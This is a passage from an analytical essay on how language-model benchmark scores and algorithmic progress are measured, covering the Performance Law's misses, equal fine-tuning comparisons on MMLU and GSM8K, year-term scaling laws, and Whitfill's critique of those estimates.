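The actual scores are uncertain too. Zheng and colleagues got 60.1 or 55.7 for Llama 65B, depending only on how the prompt labelled the questions and answers, while Meta reported 63.4. For code-davinci-002, Zheng and colleagues measured 69.1, but Touvron and colleagues quote another team's score of 77.4. Stanford CRFM set up its standardized MMLU leaderboard because problems like these make published scores hard to compare. Wu and Tang use the higher of Gemini Ultra's two scores, which came from elaborate prompting.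 With the standard score of 83.7, the residual would be −8.9 instead of −2.6.

The test setup could therefore account for a residual of four or five points for a single model, but not for the misses of 19 points or more for GPT-3, Llama 7B and the other small early models.

An average over 57 subjects can also hide large differences between them. Hendrycks and colleagues found that GPT-3 scored 69% on US foreign policy and 26% on college chemistry. *Unveiling Downstream Performance Scaling of LLMs*, a later study, gives uneven task difficulty as one reason why methods of predicting test scores still lack accuracy and reliability. It proposes grouping tasks by how their difficulty changes with scale and starting from the groups that behave predictably.

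### Large models from 2021 to 2023

The law fits many of the large models of these years fairly well. For eight of them (Gopher, Chinchilla, PaLM, Llama 65B, Llama 2 70B, Falcon 180B, DeepSeek 67B and Qwen 72B), it misses by 2.3 points on average. It did about as well on the two models that came out after the fit, overestimating OLMoE by 2.1 points and underestimating MiniCPM3 by 1.8. But these eight are a selection, and some weaker models of the period don't fit. GLM, a 2022 model with more than 100 billion parameters, scored 44.8 according to Touvron and colleagues, roughly 15 points below what the law predicts from its published shape and token count.

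The eight models are also an easier test than they seem, because most of them have similar scores. Guessing their average, 68.6, for every model would miss by 3.7 points. The law does better than that, but not by a wide margin. It is accurate for the two oldest models, predicting 60 for Gopher, which scored 60.0, and 68 for Chinchilla, which scored 67.5. Human forecasters had expected slower progress. According to Hoffmann and colleagues, experts had forecast in 2021 that the best MMLU score would reach 63.4% by June 2023, and Chinchilla passed that more than a year early.

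Results for the strongest large models give some support to Wu and Tang's suspicion that methods had improved only a little. The average residual is −0.9 for Gopher, Chinchilla and PaLM, and +1.6 for five large open models from 2024 with no guessed inputs: Llama 3.1 70B and 405B, Nemotron 340B, Qwen 1.5 72B and Qwen 2 72B. Under the law's weights, training on 1.6 times as many tokens would produce the same 2.5-point difference. Most of the difference comes from the two Qwen models, which may have had more exam-like data.

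This may understate the improvement, however. The five recent models scored between 77 and 85, while Gopher, Chinchilla and PaLM scored between 60 and 69. Each further point gets harder to gain as scores approach 100, and the law doesn't account for this below 90. If it overestimates the scores the recent models should get from scale alone, their residuals leave out some of the benefit of better methods.

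## Comparing old and new models after equal training on the test task

Wu and Tang suggested that some models beat the Performance Law's predictions because their developers had used more exam-like text. If this practice grew over time, it could also explain why the law's residuals rise from one model generation to the next. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) tested this kind of explanation on a larger set of models in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. Training on the test task means training on material that resembles a test's tasks but doesn't include its actual questions. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues regard this as acceptable, or at least unavoidable, whereas leaked test questions would make a score invalid.

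Training on the test task takes several forms. Pretraining for Qwen 1.5, OLMo 1.7 and MAP-Neo included instruction data, and StableLM 2's included some text rewritten to look more like question answering. Google and Meta chose the data mixtures for Gemma and Llama 3 partly by checking how trial versions affected benchmark scores, which favours text that helps with benchmarks even if nobody deliberately collects exam problems. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes an open version of the practice, in which a classifier scores documents by their similarity to benchmark examples and the researchers keep the top-scoring tenth of the text.

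### The November 2023 comparison

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues took 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters and estimated the pretraining compute of each as 6ND. They tested the models on MMLU and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that take several steps to solve. They then split the models at November 2023, around the time developers' reports began to mention such practices, and fitted

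A = α max(0, log C − c) + θN + r.

A is the model's accuracy, and r is the score from guessing, which is practically zero on GSM8K. The formula predicts that an older model's accuracy will stay at r until log C reaches c, then rise linearly with slope α. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' average lead over older models with the same compute. The formula gives every newer model the same lead, so θ can't show whether small models improved more than large ones.

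Before fine-tuning, the newer models led by 7.3 points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then fine-tuned all 56 models on the same data and retested them. They used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from the training sets of other benchmarks for MMLU, and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The gap shrank to about half a point on both tests, too little to distinguish from zero, with the older models slightly ahead on MMLU. The older models had gained far more from the fine-tuning, and many that had scored no better than guessing improved by more than ten points.

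The MMLU result is more precise than the GSM8K one. In a separate regression, the team estimated the newer models' remaining lead after fine-tuning at −0.4 points on MMLU, with a standard error of 0.9, and at 0.0 on GSM8K, with a standard error of 3.2. At the usual 95% margin, the true lead could be as large as 1.4 points on MMLU and about 6 on GSM8K, which is a third of the original GSM8K gap. After fine-tuning, a tenfold increase in compute adds very roughly 14 points on MMLU. This estimate is based on the compute at which scores rise above guessing and on Llama 2 70B's score of about 69. If newer methods needed only a third as much compute to reach the same score, the newer models should have led by nearly 7 points.

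Moving the cutoff to September 2023 or January 2024 makes little difference, and splitting the models by language gives a similar result. Models trained on both English and Chinese text led those trained mainly on English by 9.2 points on MMLU and 12.5 on GSM8K, and fine-tuning reduced both gaps to about one point. This fits Wu and Tang's suggestion about exam material in Chinese training data. Several of the English-Chinese models came out before November 2023, so a model's date is only a rough guide to how its developers trained it.

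### Recreating the gap

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested whether training on the test task could produce a gap like the one between newer and older models. They fine-tuned copies of the larger pre-November models and compared them with the originals. The copies led by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, slightly more than the newer models had. When the team further fine-tuned both the copies and the originals, the difference fell to 0.6 points on each test. Training on the test task can therefore produce a gap of this size, although this result alone doesn't prove that it produced the original one.

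Changing the format of the questions gives a better clue. MMLU questions list four options, and the model answers with a letter. ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, and HellaSwag, a test of common sense, normally use a "cloze" format, which leaves the list of options out of the prompt. In that format, researchers check which answer the model gives the highest probability as a continuation of the question. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues ran all three tests in both formats. The table gives the size of the gap between newer and older models in points, regardless of which group scored higher.

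| Test | Cloze format | Multiple choice | Multiple choice after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Challenge | 0.1 | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag | 1.2 | 11.4 | 0.9 |
| MMLU | 0.8 | 7.3 | 0.5 |

The questions are the same in both formats, but the newer models have a clear lead only when they have to pick a letter. Leaked questions probably don't explain this, because a model that had memorized the answers should have done better in both formats. The team concludes that newer models score higher on MMLU largely because they are better at multiple choice, not necessarily because they know more. Cloze scores on MMLU cover a narrower range, which would make a real difference in knowledge look smaller, but that doesn't easily explain why a 12-point gap on ARC disappears.

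The fine-tuning data for ARC and HellaSwag were the same multiple-choice questions used for MMLU, so practice with the format was enough, without practice on each test.

This helps to explain the Performance Law's worst misses, which were on small early models that scored no better than guessing. The eight Pythia models of 2022 were of this kind, all scoring at chance on MMLU, while the Qwen 1.5 models did much better for their compute. After equal fine-tuning, Pythia, Llama 2 and Qwen 1.5 followed much the same trend. The fine-tuned UnifiedQA had beaten a much larger GPT-3 model, an early sign of how much practice with questions can raise scores.

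### Harder tests and chat models

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues repeated the comparison on five harder tests without preparing new fine-tuning data for them. MMLU Pro is a harder version of MMLU with ten answer choices per question, and GPQA has graduate-level science questions. MuSR and BBH test reasoning, and MATH Level 5 contains the hardest problems from a mathematics benchmark.

| Test | Gap before fine-tuning | Gap after fine-tuning |
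|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro | 3.6 | 2.4 |
| GPQA | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| MuSR | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| BBH | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| MATH Level 5 | 1.6 | 1.3 |

The gaps on MMLU Pro and MATH Level 5 remained statistically significant. The team thinks the fine-tuning data may not have been similar enough to these tests, since most of its questions had four options and its mathematics contained less formal notation. When they cut MMLU Pro down to four options, the gap was 1.6 points and no longer significant. They have no similar check for MATH Level 5, so newer models may really have been better at hard mathematics. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* also finds that the capability boundary is still advancing there. The GPQA gap disappeared, but the best and worst models were only about ten points apart on that test, which weakens this evidence.

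Another 36 models, all with instruction or chat training, gave similar results on the original two tests. The newer ones led by 6.3 points on MMLU and 15.4 on GSM8K, and fine-tuning reduced these gaps to 0.1 and 2.7. The older chat models needed more practice even though instruction data often include benchmark material. The team's explanation is that developers in early 2023 tuned chat models mainly to give answers people liked, and only later aimed at benchmark scores as well.

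Developers often care most about the best score anyone has achieved with a given amount of compute. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues plotted this frontier for the older models alone and then for all 56 models, and measured the area between the two curves. Fine-tuning shrank it from 0.18 to 0.03 on MMLU and from 0.42 to 0.08 on GSM8K. Some improvement remained, but only about a sixth of what the original scores suggested on MMLU and a fifth on GSM8K. Fine-tuning also changed how the models ranked. The average model moved 7.7 places in the GSM8K ranking, and one moved 21, according to a later version of the paper.

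That version also questions what developers mean by "high-quality" data, which was central to Wu and Tang's account of progress. Researchers often judge a dataset's quality by the benchmark scores of models trained on it, so a dataset may look better only because it contains more material resembling the tests. In one competition, the winning dataset was made with a filter that used a popular post-training dataset as its example of good text.

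### Sudden gains on MMLU

The same experiments also provide evidence about sudden jumps in performance with scale. Without fine-tuning, the older models score at chance on MMLU until pretraining compute reaches about 10²² operations, and then improve quickly. To see how fine-tuning affects this pattern, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested the older models at several points during the process. They also fitted a straight line to accuracy against log compute, and the last column gives the share of the variation in scores that this line explains.

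| Fine-tuning examples | Compute at which scores rise above chance | Share explained by a straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3 × 10²² | 63% |
| 6,400 | 5.6 × 10²¹ | 80% |
| 16,000 | 1.1 × 10²¹ | 91% |
| 64,000 | 5.6 × 10²⁰ | 95% |

The starting point fell by a factor of more than twenty, from roughly the compute of Pythia 6.9B to that of Pythia 410M. On GSM8K, it fell from 2.2 × 10²² to 1.3 × 10²¹ FLOPs after training on 320,000 examples, but a straight line still explained only 86% of the variation.

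The way tests are marked doesn't seem to fully explain sudden abilities, though other researchers had argued that it mostly does. A model may slowly give more probability to the right answer, but its accuracy doesn't change until that answer becomes its first choice. The Brier score uses the probabilities themselves, so it should remove a jump caused only by this effect. But Brier scores on MMLU still improve sharply between 10²² and 10²³ operations, as do those on the multiple-choice forms of ARC and HellaSwag. In the cloze format, even plain accuracy rises smoothly.

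The jump on MMLU therefore seems to come mainly from learning how to answer multiple-choice questions. Small models strongly tend to pick option A whatever the question, which hides anything they know about the subject. GPT-3's sharp rise between its two largest versions probably has a similar cause, at least in part. The ability to handle the format did appear abruptly as untuned models grew, so the jump was real, but a sudden gain in knowledge would have been much more interesting.

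### What equal practice can hide

Testing models after fine-tuning measures what they can do with training on the task, but most users never fine-tune a model. A model that answers a new kind of question correctly at the first attempt is more useful than one that first needs 100,000 examples, especially to people with many kinds of question. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues reply that developers rarely release base models without adapting them, so performance after adaptation is the better guide. Their argument is good for choosing a model to build on but less convincing for measuring progress, because one of developers' aims has been to get a model to use what it learned without special preparation.

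*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) measures how much information someone must supply to bring a model to a given score. Pretraining made good scores on GSM8K reachable for SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, but its score kept improving until about 6 gigabytes of information had been added. Post-training raised the model's mathematics score from 58.4% to 82.8% and greatly reduced the information needed to reach its best performance. A comparison after equal fine-tuning would leave out much of the benefit of post-training.

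The fine-tuning data can itself be a product of progress. Researchers generated much of the mathematics data with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so nobody could have trained a model on it in 2021. The GSM8K result therefore can't show that the makers of the older models could have reached the same scores with the methods of their own time.

Comparing models at equal total compute may hide another improvement. Developers now often train small models for much longer than Chinchilla's proportions recommend, because small models are cheaper to run. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues point out that these models keep up with larger, older ones at the same compute, and that Llama 3 8B closely matches Llama 2 70B. The corrected loss law predicts a loss of 2.02 for Llama 3 8B and 1.96 for Llama 2 70B, and by its constants a well-balanced model could reach 2.02 with about a sixth of Llama 3 8B's compute.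 That factor of six is rough, because the law may not hold at nearly 2,000 tokens per parameter. But if it is even partly right, Meta had found better data or methods and used the gain to make the model smaller, and θ would still be zero.

### Whether the fine-tuning was fair

Long pretraining could also put newer models at a disadvantage in the fine-tuning itself. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter OLMo model saved at different stages of pretraining. After instruction tuning, the version trained on 3 trillion tokens did 2 to 3% worse than the one trained on 2.3 trillion, although it had done better before tuning. They think longer pretraining makes a model's parameters more sensitive to change, so that fine-tuning destroys more of what the model has learned. They didn't see this decline in the 7-billion-parameter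 OLMo model at up to 3 trillion tokens. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) finds only mild harm from overtraining, too small to make Chinchilla's ratio of tokens to parameters the best choice again.

In the November 2023 comparison, Llama 3 8B, Gemma 7B and several other recent models got worse when Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues fine-tuned them at the standard learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the parameters. The team used a rate ten times lower for these models. They also tried five rates on MMLU and gave each newer model its best one, while the older models kept their original settings. This moved the gap only from −0.5 to +0.5 points, so an unfair learning rate probably doesn't explain the MMLU result. They did not run the same check on GSM8K.

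Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2025), in *Front-Loading Reasoning*, provide good evidence against the more general worry that enough fine-tuning might make any two models look alike. They pretrained 8-billion-parameter models from scratch on a trillion tokens each. Worked reasoning problems made up a fifth of the text for some models and none of it for one. The models with early reasoning data stayed ahead through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and finished with a 19% lead on expert-level tests. The model without it couldn't catch up even with more fine-tuning.

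Equal fine-tuning can therefore leave a real advantage, which makes the vanished MMLU gap more informative. But the experiment also weakens the method's assumption, made by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, that a moderate amount of fine-tuning makes up for any lack of task-like data in pretraining. It clearly didn't for the reasoning problems in this experiment. A gap that remains after equal fine-tuning, like the one on MATH Level 5, could still be partly due to training on the test task.

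The sample also limits the conclusion. Most of the older models date from late 2022 and 2023, and the newest of the 56 models is from June 2024, so the comparison covers little more than a year of progress. None of the newer models has more than 20 billion parameters, so the study is most informative about small models, where the Performance Law's drift was largest, and provides little evidence about the biggest models of 2024.

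### Rankings after fine-tuning

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, applied the method to 61 models and 24 benchmarks, fine-tuning each model separately for each benchmark. They tested whether different benchmarks would then rank the models in the same order. On average, two benchmarks agreed about which of two models was better roughly 76% of the time before fine-tuning and 88% afterwards. (The average Kendall's τ, a measure of agreement between rankings, rose from 0.52 to 0.76.) Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks.

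A single underlying factor accounted for 70% of the variation in scores before fine-tuning and 86% afterwards, and this factor rose with pretraining compute. This suggests that much of a model's apparent strength on one kind of test comes from differences in preparation. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* offers similar evidence. Base models trained with more compute sometimes score lower than those trained with less, but the best scores after post-training rise much more steadily with compute.

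Fine-tuning could create this agreement by itself. To check, Zhang and colleagues measured how well the base models predicted text written in 2025, after all the models had been released. Ranking the models by perplexity on this text before fine-tuning gave an order similar to their rankings on the 24 tests afterward, with an average τ of 0.78. So the later rankings mostly reflect differences that existed before fine-tuning. The choice of tests probably raised the agreement a little, since the team had excluded six benchmarks for anomalies such as fine-tuning failing to improve more than a fifth of the models.

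Zhang and colleagues call what they measure a model's "potential", as opposed to its performance as released. In the July 2025 version of their paper, they recommended fine-tuning before testing as a default part of benchmarking. In the 2026 version, they present it as a complement to ordinary testing, which seems right given how much unprompted performance matters. Fine-tuning is also impractical for many leading models, because some companies don't easily allow outsiders to do it.

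### Reasoning models

All the models in the November 2023 comparison came out before OpenAI's o1 and the later reasoning models, which developers train with reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, tried to extend the comparison to these reasoning models. Ordinary fine-tuning was too unreliable for this. One small model's accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems varied by more than 16 points depending on which 1,000 training examples the researchers used.

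They replaced it with two rounds of reinforcement learning. In the first, the model practises on a single problem with a known answer, which teaches it the format. In the second, it answers the benchmark's own questions many times, and the training rewards whichever answer it gives most often. This round doesn't use the correct answers. When Wang and Heckel trained models on only half of the questions, the models did almost as well on the other half, so the results don't seem to depend much on training on the test questions themselves.

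They applied this to the 7-billion-parameter base model Qwen2.5-Math and to versions of it that other teams had trained for reasoning. As released, the reasoning versions led the base model by about 27 points on average, but the lead almost vanished after the extra training. The effect was larger for the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, whose base model solved 0.6% of the problems on one mathematics test, compared with 50% for a version trained for reasoning. After equal training, the base model scored 40.5% and the reasoning version 46.3%.

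Wang and Heckel conclude that many reported gains in reasoning come from familiarity with the task. Another reading is possible because the preparation is itself reinforcement learning, the method developers used to produce many of the reasoning models. Giving it to the base model may add the improvement under study as well as remove a difference in familiarity. The comparison is also between versions of the same base model, so it is not direct evidence about whether base models improved from one year to the next.

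One group of models, the DeepSeek-R1-Distill models, kept its lead. DeepSeek made them by training smaller models on the written reasoning of its much stronger R1. They stayed ahead even though the test cut answers off at 3,072 tokens, which is short for a model that reasons at length. Wang and Heckel take this as a sign that learning from a stronger model can add reasoning ability that practice on the task doesn't. Their comparisons of base and reasoning models stopped at 7 billion parameters, so they don't show how much of the largest reasoning models' lead would remain after equal training on the task.

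## Scaling laws with a term for the year

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues added the release date to the loss law and fitted it to models from 2012 to 2023, a longer period than the November 2023 comparison covered. They wanted to know how much of the fall in loss came from better methods and how much from larger models and more data.

### Effective parameters and effective data

Better methods let a developer get more out of each parameter and each token. Ho and colleagues express this by replacing the real numbers of parameters and tokens with larger, "effective" ones. For a model released t years after some reference date, these are

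N_eff = N × e^(nt) and D_eff = D × e^(dt),

where n and d are yearly growth rates. Putting N_eff and D_eff into the loss law in place of N and D gives

L = E + (A/N^α) × e^(−αnt) + (B/D^β) × e^(−βdt).

The two exponential factors are the year term. They shrink both penalties as the date advances, even when N and D stay the same.

A fit to models gives the exponents α and β, which describe how loss falls with scale, and the products αn and βd, which describe how it falls with time. Dividing each product by its exponent gives the growth rates n and d. Training compute is roughly 6ND, so effective compute is 6 × N_eff × D_eff and grows at the rate n + d. It doubles every ln 2 ÷ (n + d) years, and the physical compute needed for a given loss halves in the same time.

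| | Exponent | Year coefficient | Growth rate | Yearly factor | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 0.068 | 0.004 | 0.06 | 1.06 | 12 years |
| Tokens | 0.040 | 0.036 | 0.90 | 2.46 | 9.2 months |
| Compute | | | 0.96 | 2.61 | 8.7 months |

The published doubling time is slightly shorter, 8.4 months, because it is the median of many refits to randomly resampled data.

In this fit, almost all of the improvement comes from needing fewer tokens, but the split between parameters and tokens is unreliable. Refits with a high year coefficient for parameters tended to have a low one for tokens, and neither coefficient was distinguishable from zero on its own. The data can show that older models performed worse for their size and training data, but they give little evidence of whether the penalty for limited parameters or the one for limited tokens shrank. The estimated growth of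 effective compute varies less between refits because it combines both effects.

### Results for 2012 to 2023

Ho and colleagues collected over 400 models, mostly from about 200 published papers, and tested 25 models themselves. Fitting the law requires a model's release date, parameter count, training set size, and perplexity on at least one of three standard texts, and about 231 models had all four. Two of the texts consist of Wikipedia articles, and the third is an older collection called Penn Treebank. The models span eight orders of magnitude in compute, and over half are not transformers.

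The team tried about 90 versions of the law and compared them by leaving out one model at a time and predicting its loss. Their preferred version has separate constants A and B for each text but the same exponents and year coefficients for all three. It sets E to zero because the data were too noisy to estimate it. Its predictions for the left-out models matched their real losses with an R² of about 0.91. Some versions in which the exponents changed over time did nearly as well, so it is unclear whether better methods help equally at every scale.

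The 95% interval for the doubling time runs from 4.5 to 14.3 months. Pooling the ten best versions gives 7.8 months, with an interval of 1.5 to 17.6. In the final conference paper, Ho and colleagues revised the preferred estimate to 6.1 months, but their summary still gives about 8 months, now with a wider 90% interval of roughly 2 to 22.

Ho and colleagues estimate that from 2014 to 2023, better methods improved performance as much as 22,000 times more compute would have. Physical compute grew about a million-fold in that time, so effective compute grew about 22 billion-fold. The figure of 22,000 is very sensitive to the doubling time. It assumes a doubling every 7.5 months, and a doubling every 8.4 months would give about 7,400. They also point out that they never saw a compute saving of even 10,000-fold between any two models in their data. Few early researchers trained language models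 with enormous amounts of compute, so there are few early models to compare directly with today's.

The team divided the credit between scaling and methods using Shapley values, a technique from game theory that adds the causes of an improvement one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the effect of each. Between pairs of well-known models, scaling accounted for 60–95% of the improvement and methods for the rest. Methods mattered most in the early years. They supplied about 41% of the improvement from a 2012 network to a 2016 LSTM, but only 7% of that from a 2018 transformer to GPT-3. The team thinks the share due to methods fell because developers began to increase compute much faster, and that progress in methods did not slow.

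They also checked whether the pace had changed by allowing different rates before and after a cutoff year. Of the cutoffs from 2016 to 2020, only the start of 2017 made a pronounced difference, with faster progress afterwards. For the others, progress was usually only slightly faster afterwards. The test is too weak to rule out a modest speed-up. Researchers introduced the transformer in 2017, and its compute-equivalent gain is about 7 in a separate fit, with an interval of 3 to 46.

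### Fifty-fold savings or none

A halving every 8.4 months compounds to a 52-fold reduction over four years, with a 95% interval of 10-fold to 1,600-fold. The Performance Law has no term for the year, so it implies no reduction over time.

The conflict can be measured in exam points. In the year-term fit, effective data grow by 1.3 doublings a year, and each doubling of tokens adds 3.7 points in the Performance Law. If an effective token counts like a real one, older models should score below the Performance Law's predictions by about 4.8 points for each year before mid-2024.

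| Model | Years before mid-2024 | Shortfall implied by the year term | Real shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 4.0 | 19 | 19 |
| Gopher | 2.5 | 12 | 0 |
| Chinchilla | 2.3 | 11 | 0–1 |
| Llama 65B | 1.3 | 6 | 5 |
| Llama 7B | 1.3 | 6 | 19 |

The conversion is rough, but it shows that neither law describes all the older models. The law with the year term fits GPT-3 and Llama 65B closely. It is off by more than ten points for Gopher and Chinchilla, which scored as if methods had not improved since, and it greatly underestimates Llama 7B's shortfall.

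Some of the disagreement arises because loss on Wikipedia text and MMLU scores measure different abilities. MMLU requires a model to pick a letter from four options, which many small early models couldn't do. Practice can raise MMLU scores steeply while barely changing loss, because predicting Wikipedia text doesn't require that skill. Loss can also improve for reasons that do little for exam scores. Models predict the next word better when they see more of the preceding text, and developers have steadily lengthened the passages that models can process. Ho and colleagues estimate that the yearly reduction in loss from longer passages could be 10–60% as large as the reduction they attribute to better methods.

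The year term mostly describes models far smaller than those the Performance Law predicts best. About 80% of the models with known compute in the year-term data were trained with between 4 × 10¹⁷ and 10²² operations, while GPT-3 used 3 × 10²³. The Performance Law's residuals drift much more among small models than among large ones, so a large year effect in a sample of mostly small models is less surprising.

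The transformer doesn't explain the conflict, although every model that Wu and Tang tested already benefited from some version of it. Dividing the 22,000-fold total by the transformer's sevenfold gain leaves about 3,000, which is still about a 35-fold saving every four years.

Better data can explain some of it. Neither law includes text quality, so Ho and colleagues can't separate cleaner data from methods that learn more from the same data. Their year term assigns every model the average quality for its date. The developers of Gopher and Chinchilla had a large supply of books, so their data may have been well above that average. A few early models could then match the 2024 standard even if most developers took years to reach it.

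### Whitfill's criticism

The year term is already hard to estimate because compute has grown over time. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, identified a further problem. Some developers have better methods than others at the same date, but fitting a year term means assuming their methods are equally good. A developer may also choose how much data and compute to use after seeing how well its methods work.

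This can bias the estimate in either direction. If the developers with the best methods also use the most data, a fit will attribute some of the effect of their methods to the data, and so overestimate the benefit of scale and underestimate progress over time. But a developer with better methods might instead release a leading model without collecting so much data. In that case the fit will underestimate the benefit of scale and overestimate progress.

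Whitfill simulated both cases using the real dataset sizes and dates, with a true rate of progress of 45% a year. When better methods tended to go with larger datasets (a correlation of 0.5), the fitted rate was only 16.5% a year. When they tended to go with smaller datasets (a correlation of −0.5), it was 93%. These results depend on how much developers differ, which Whitfill had to assume.

Whitfill compared exponents to judge which bias is more likely. The fit with a year term has β ≈ 0.04, but Hoffmann's experiments, which held methods fixed, gave about 0.37. The growth rate of effective data is the year coefficient divided by β, so using the larger exponent would reduce it from 0.90 to about 0.10 a year. Whitfill therefore suggests that the historical estimate may be about nine times too high.

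The factor of nine applies to the growth rate, so its effect compounds. Dividing the growth rate of effective compute by nine reduces the 52-fold saving over four years to about 1.6-fold, and the 22,000-fold gain to roughly threefold. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* describes Whitfill's result as a possible reduction of about an order of magnitude, which is correct for the rate but far too small for the total. A 1.6-fold saving would remove most of the conflict with the Performance Law, but would not explain GPT-3's 19-point shortfall.

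Whitfill calls the factor of nine very much a first-pass argument, and it is probably too large. Hoffmann's law has a separate term E, so its exponent describes only the part of the loss that can fall. Ho's preferred law sets E to zero, so its exponents describe the total loss, which falls more slowly. The year coefficient comes from the same law and is smaller for the same reason. Dividing it by Hoffmann's exponent therefore mixes a rate for the total loss with a rate for only the part that can fall. Kaplan's experiments, like Hoffmann's, held methods fixed, but his law has no E. He found loss falls roughly as compute to the power −0.048, almost the same as the −0.05 implied by Ho's fit.

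Ho and colleagues had noticed that their exponents differed from Hoffmann's, but explained this differently: the laws have similar slopes over the range of compute where most of their models lie. They also tried versions that included E, and the exponents hardly changed. The size of the bias therefore remains unknown, but Whitfill is still right that no amount of data from released models can show how a developer's choice of scale depended on methods that outsiders never saw. Whitfill recommends experiments that deliberately vary compute or methods, as the studies that rebuild older training methods do.

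### The reply and the newer estimates

Anson Ho, a joint first author of the 2024 study, replied in February 2026 in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. He called the criticism "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" and agreed that growth might be as much as nine times slower than his estimate. Whitfill had also found a bug in the study's code, but it made little difference. Ho still thinks that the compute needed for a given capability falls several-fold each year. His best guess, which includes post-training, is tenfold, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50.

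One of his reasons is that different estimation methods all suggest fast rates, which he doubts is a coincidence, though he admits that most share similar weaknesses. He also compares GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model of 2025 that used about the same training compute and does much better on MMLU. From the relationship between compute and scores in other GPT models, he estimates a 2- to 5-fold saving in compute a year. The comparison is useful because growth in compute can't explain the difference in scores. However, nobody gave the two models equal practice with exam questions before comparing them, so better preparation for the test may explain part of the gap.

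Ho doubts that new algorithms alone could produce such savings. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so a tenfold gain in efficiency each year would make the newer model about a million times more efficient, although their designs are not that different. He thinks most of the gain comes from better data, including synthetic text and distillation, where a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the training compute. Researchers usually leave out the teacher's compute when they count the small model's, so much of the gain from distillation will show up in a year term as progress in methods.

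Ho, Denain and colleagues excluded distilled models and still found rapid progress in benchmark scores. They averaged the effect of compute across three Llama families and estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year, with a range from no reduction to a 50-fold reduction. Their central figures imply that better methods would raise capability by about 0.3 units a year at fixed compute, while the best models improved by 0.55 units a year. Better methods would then account for over half of recent progress at the frontier, a much larger share than Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues found for language modelling up to 2023.

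*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, a research institute that works on the risks of advanced AI, gives an even higher estimate. It finds that the compute needed to reach a given capability fell 16- to 60-fold per year between 2023 and 2025, including gains from post-training. It fits a line through the models that reached each level of capability with the least compute so far. This measures how quickly the most efficient developers can catch up with an existing level, which may be much faster than the average developer improves. The line can also depend on very few models. Ho gives the example of GPT-5, which came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the compute. A line through those two models would imply that the compute needed falls more than 200 million-fold per year.

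Researchers still use the original estimate despite its problems. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) pools the 8.4-month doubling time with three other estimates to model whether AI systems could accelerate AI research without more computing power. The lowest estimate, about 9% a year, counts only gains that are the same at every scale. The highest, 3.2-fold a year, is based on falling prices for running models. In Tadepalli's simulations, uncertainty about the rate of progress contributes more to the uncertainty of the outcome than all the other inputs together.

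### Differences between companies

One way to relax the assumption that all developers are equally good is to give each one its own term in the law. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, did this for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They used scores on MMLU-Pro, the harder version of MMLU, adjusted so that guessing scores zero. Their formula is

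ln(score/(1 − score)) = constant + b × log₁₀(C) + period + company + residual.

The left side of the equation is the log-odds of a correct answer, which turns the S-shaped curve of scores into a straight line. The equation uses three release periods, separate terms for ten major developers, and broad groups for all other developers. The residual covers whatever is specific to a single model.

Ten times as much compute raises the log-odds by 0.789. Models from the last period, which starts in July 2024, have log-odds 0.692 higher than models from before October 2023 with the same compute and type of developer. Shared progress therefore reduced the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 10^(0.692/0.789), or about 7.5. The midpoints of the two periods are about 20 months apart, so the compute needed halved roughly every 7 months, which is close to the historical estimate from loss.

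But this gain came as a jump rather than steadily. The middle period, which began in October 2023, already shows an advantage of 0.702, and the regression shows no further shared progress after that. The jump comes at almost the same time as the one that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues linked to training on the test task. In their study, fine-tuning the models equally removed only part of the newer models' lead on MMLU-Pro, so such training may explain some of the 7.5-fold gain but probably not all.

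The result also depends heavily on which models are in the sample. The factors below are calculated from the coefficients that Mertens and colleagues published for each group of models.

| Sample | Models | Log-odds gained from tenfold compute | Shared saving in compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| All developers | 809 | 0.79 | 7.5-fold |
| Major developers | 122 | 0.89 | 2.2-fold |
| Major developers, smaller half | 61 | 1.10 | 1.7-fold |
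| Major developers, larger half | 61 | 0.47 | 51-fold |

For the major developers as a whole and for their smaller models, the shared gain is too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The 51-fold figure is partly due to the low value of extra compute in that group. When ten times the compute adds little, even a modest improvement over time looks like an enormous saving in compute. Ho, Denain and colleagues had the same problem with Llama 3.1, the family with the flattest slope and the fastest estimated progress.

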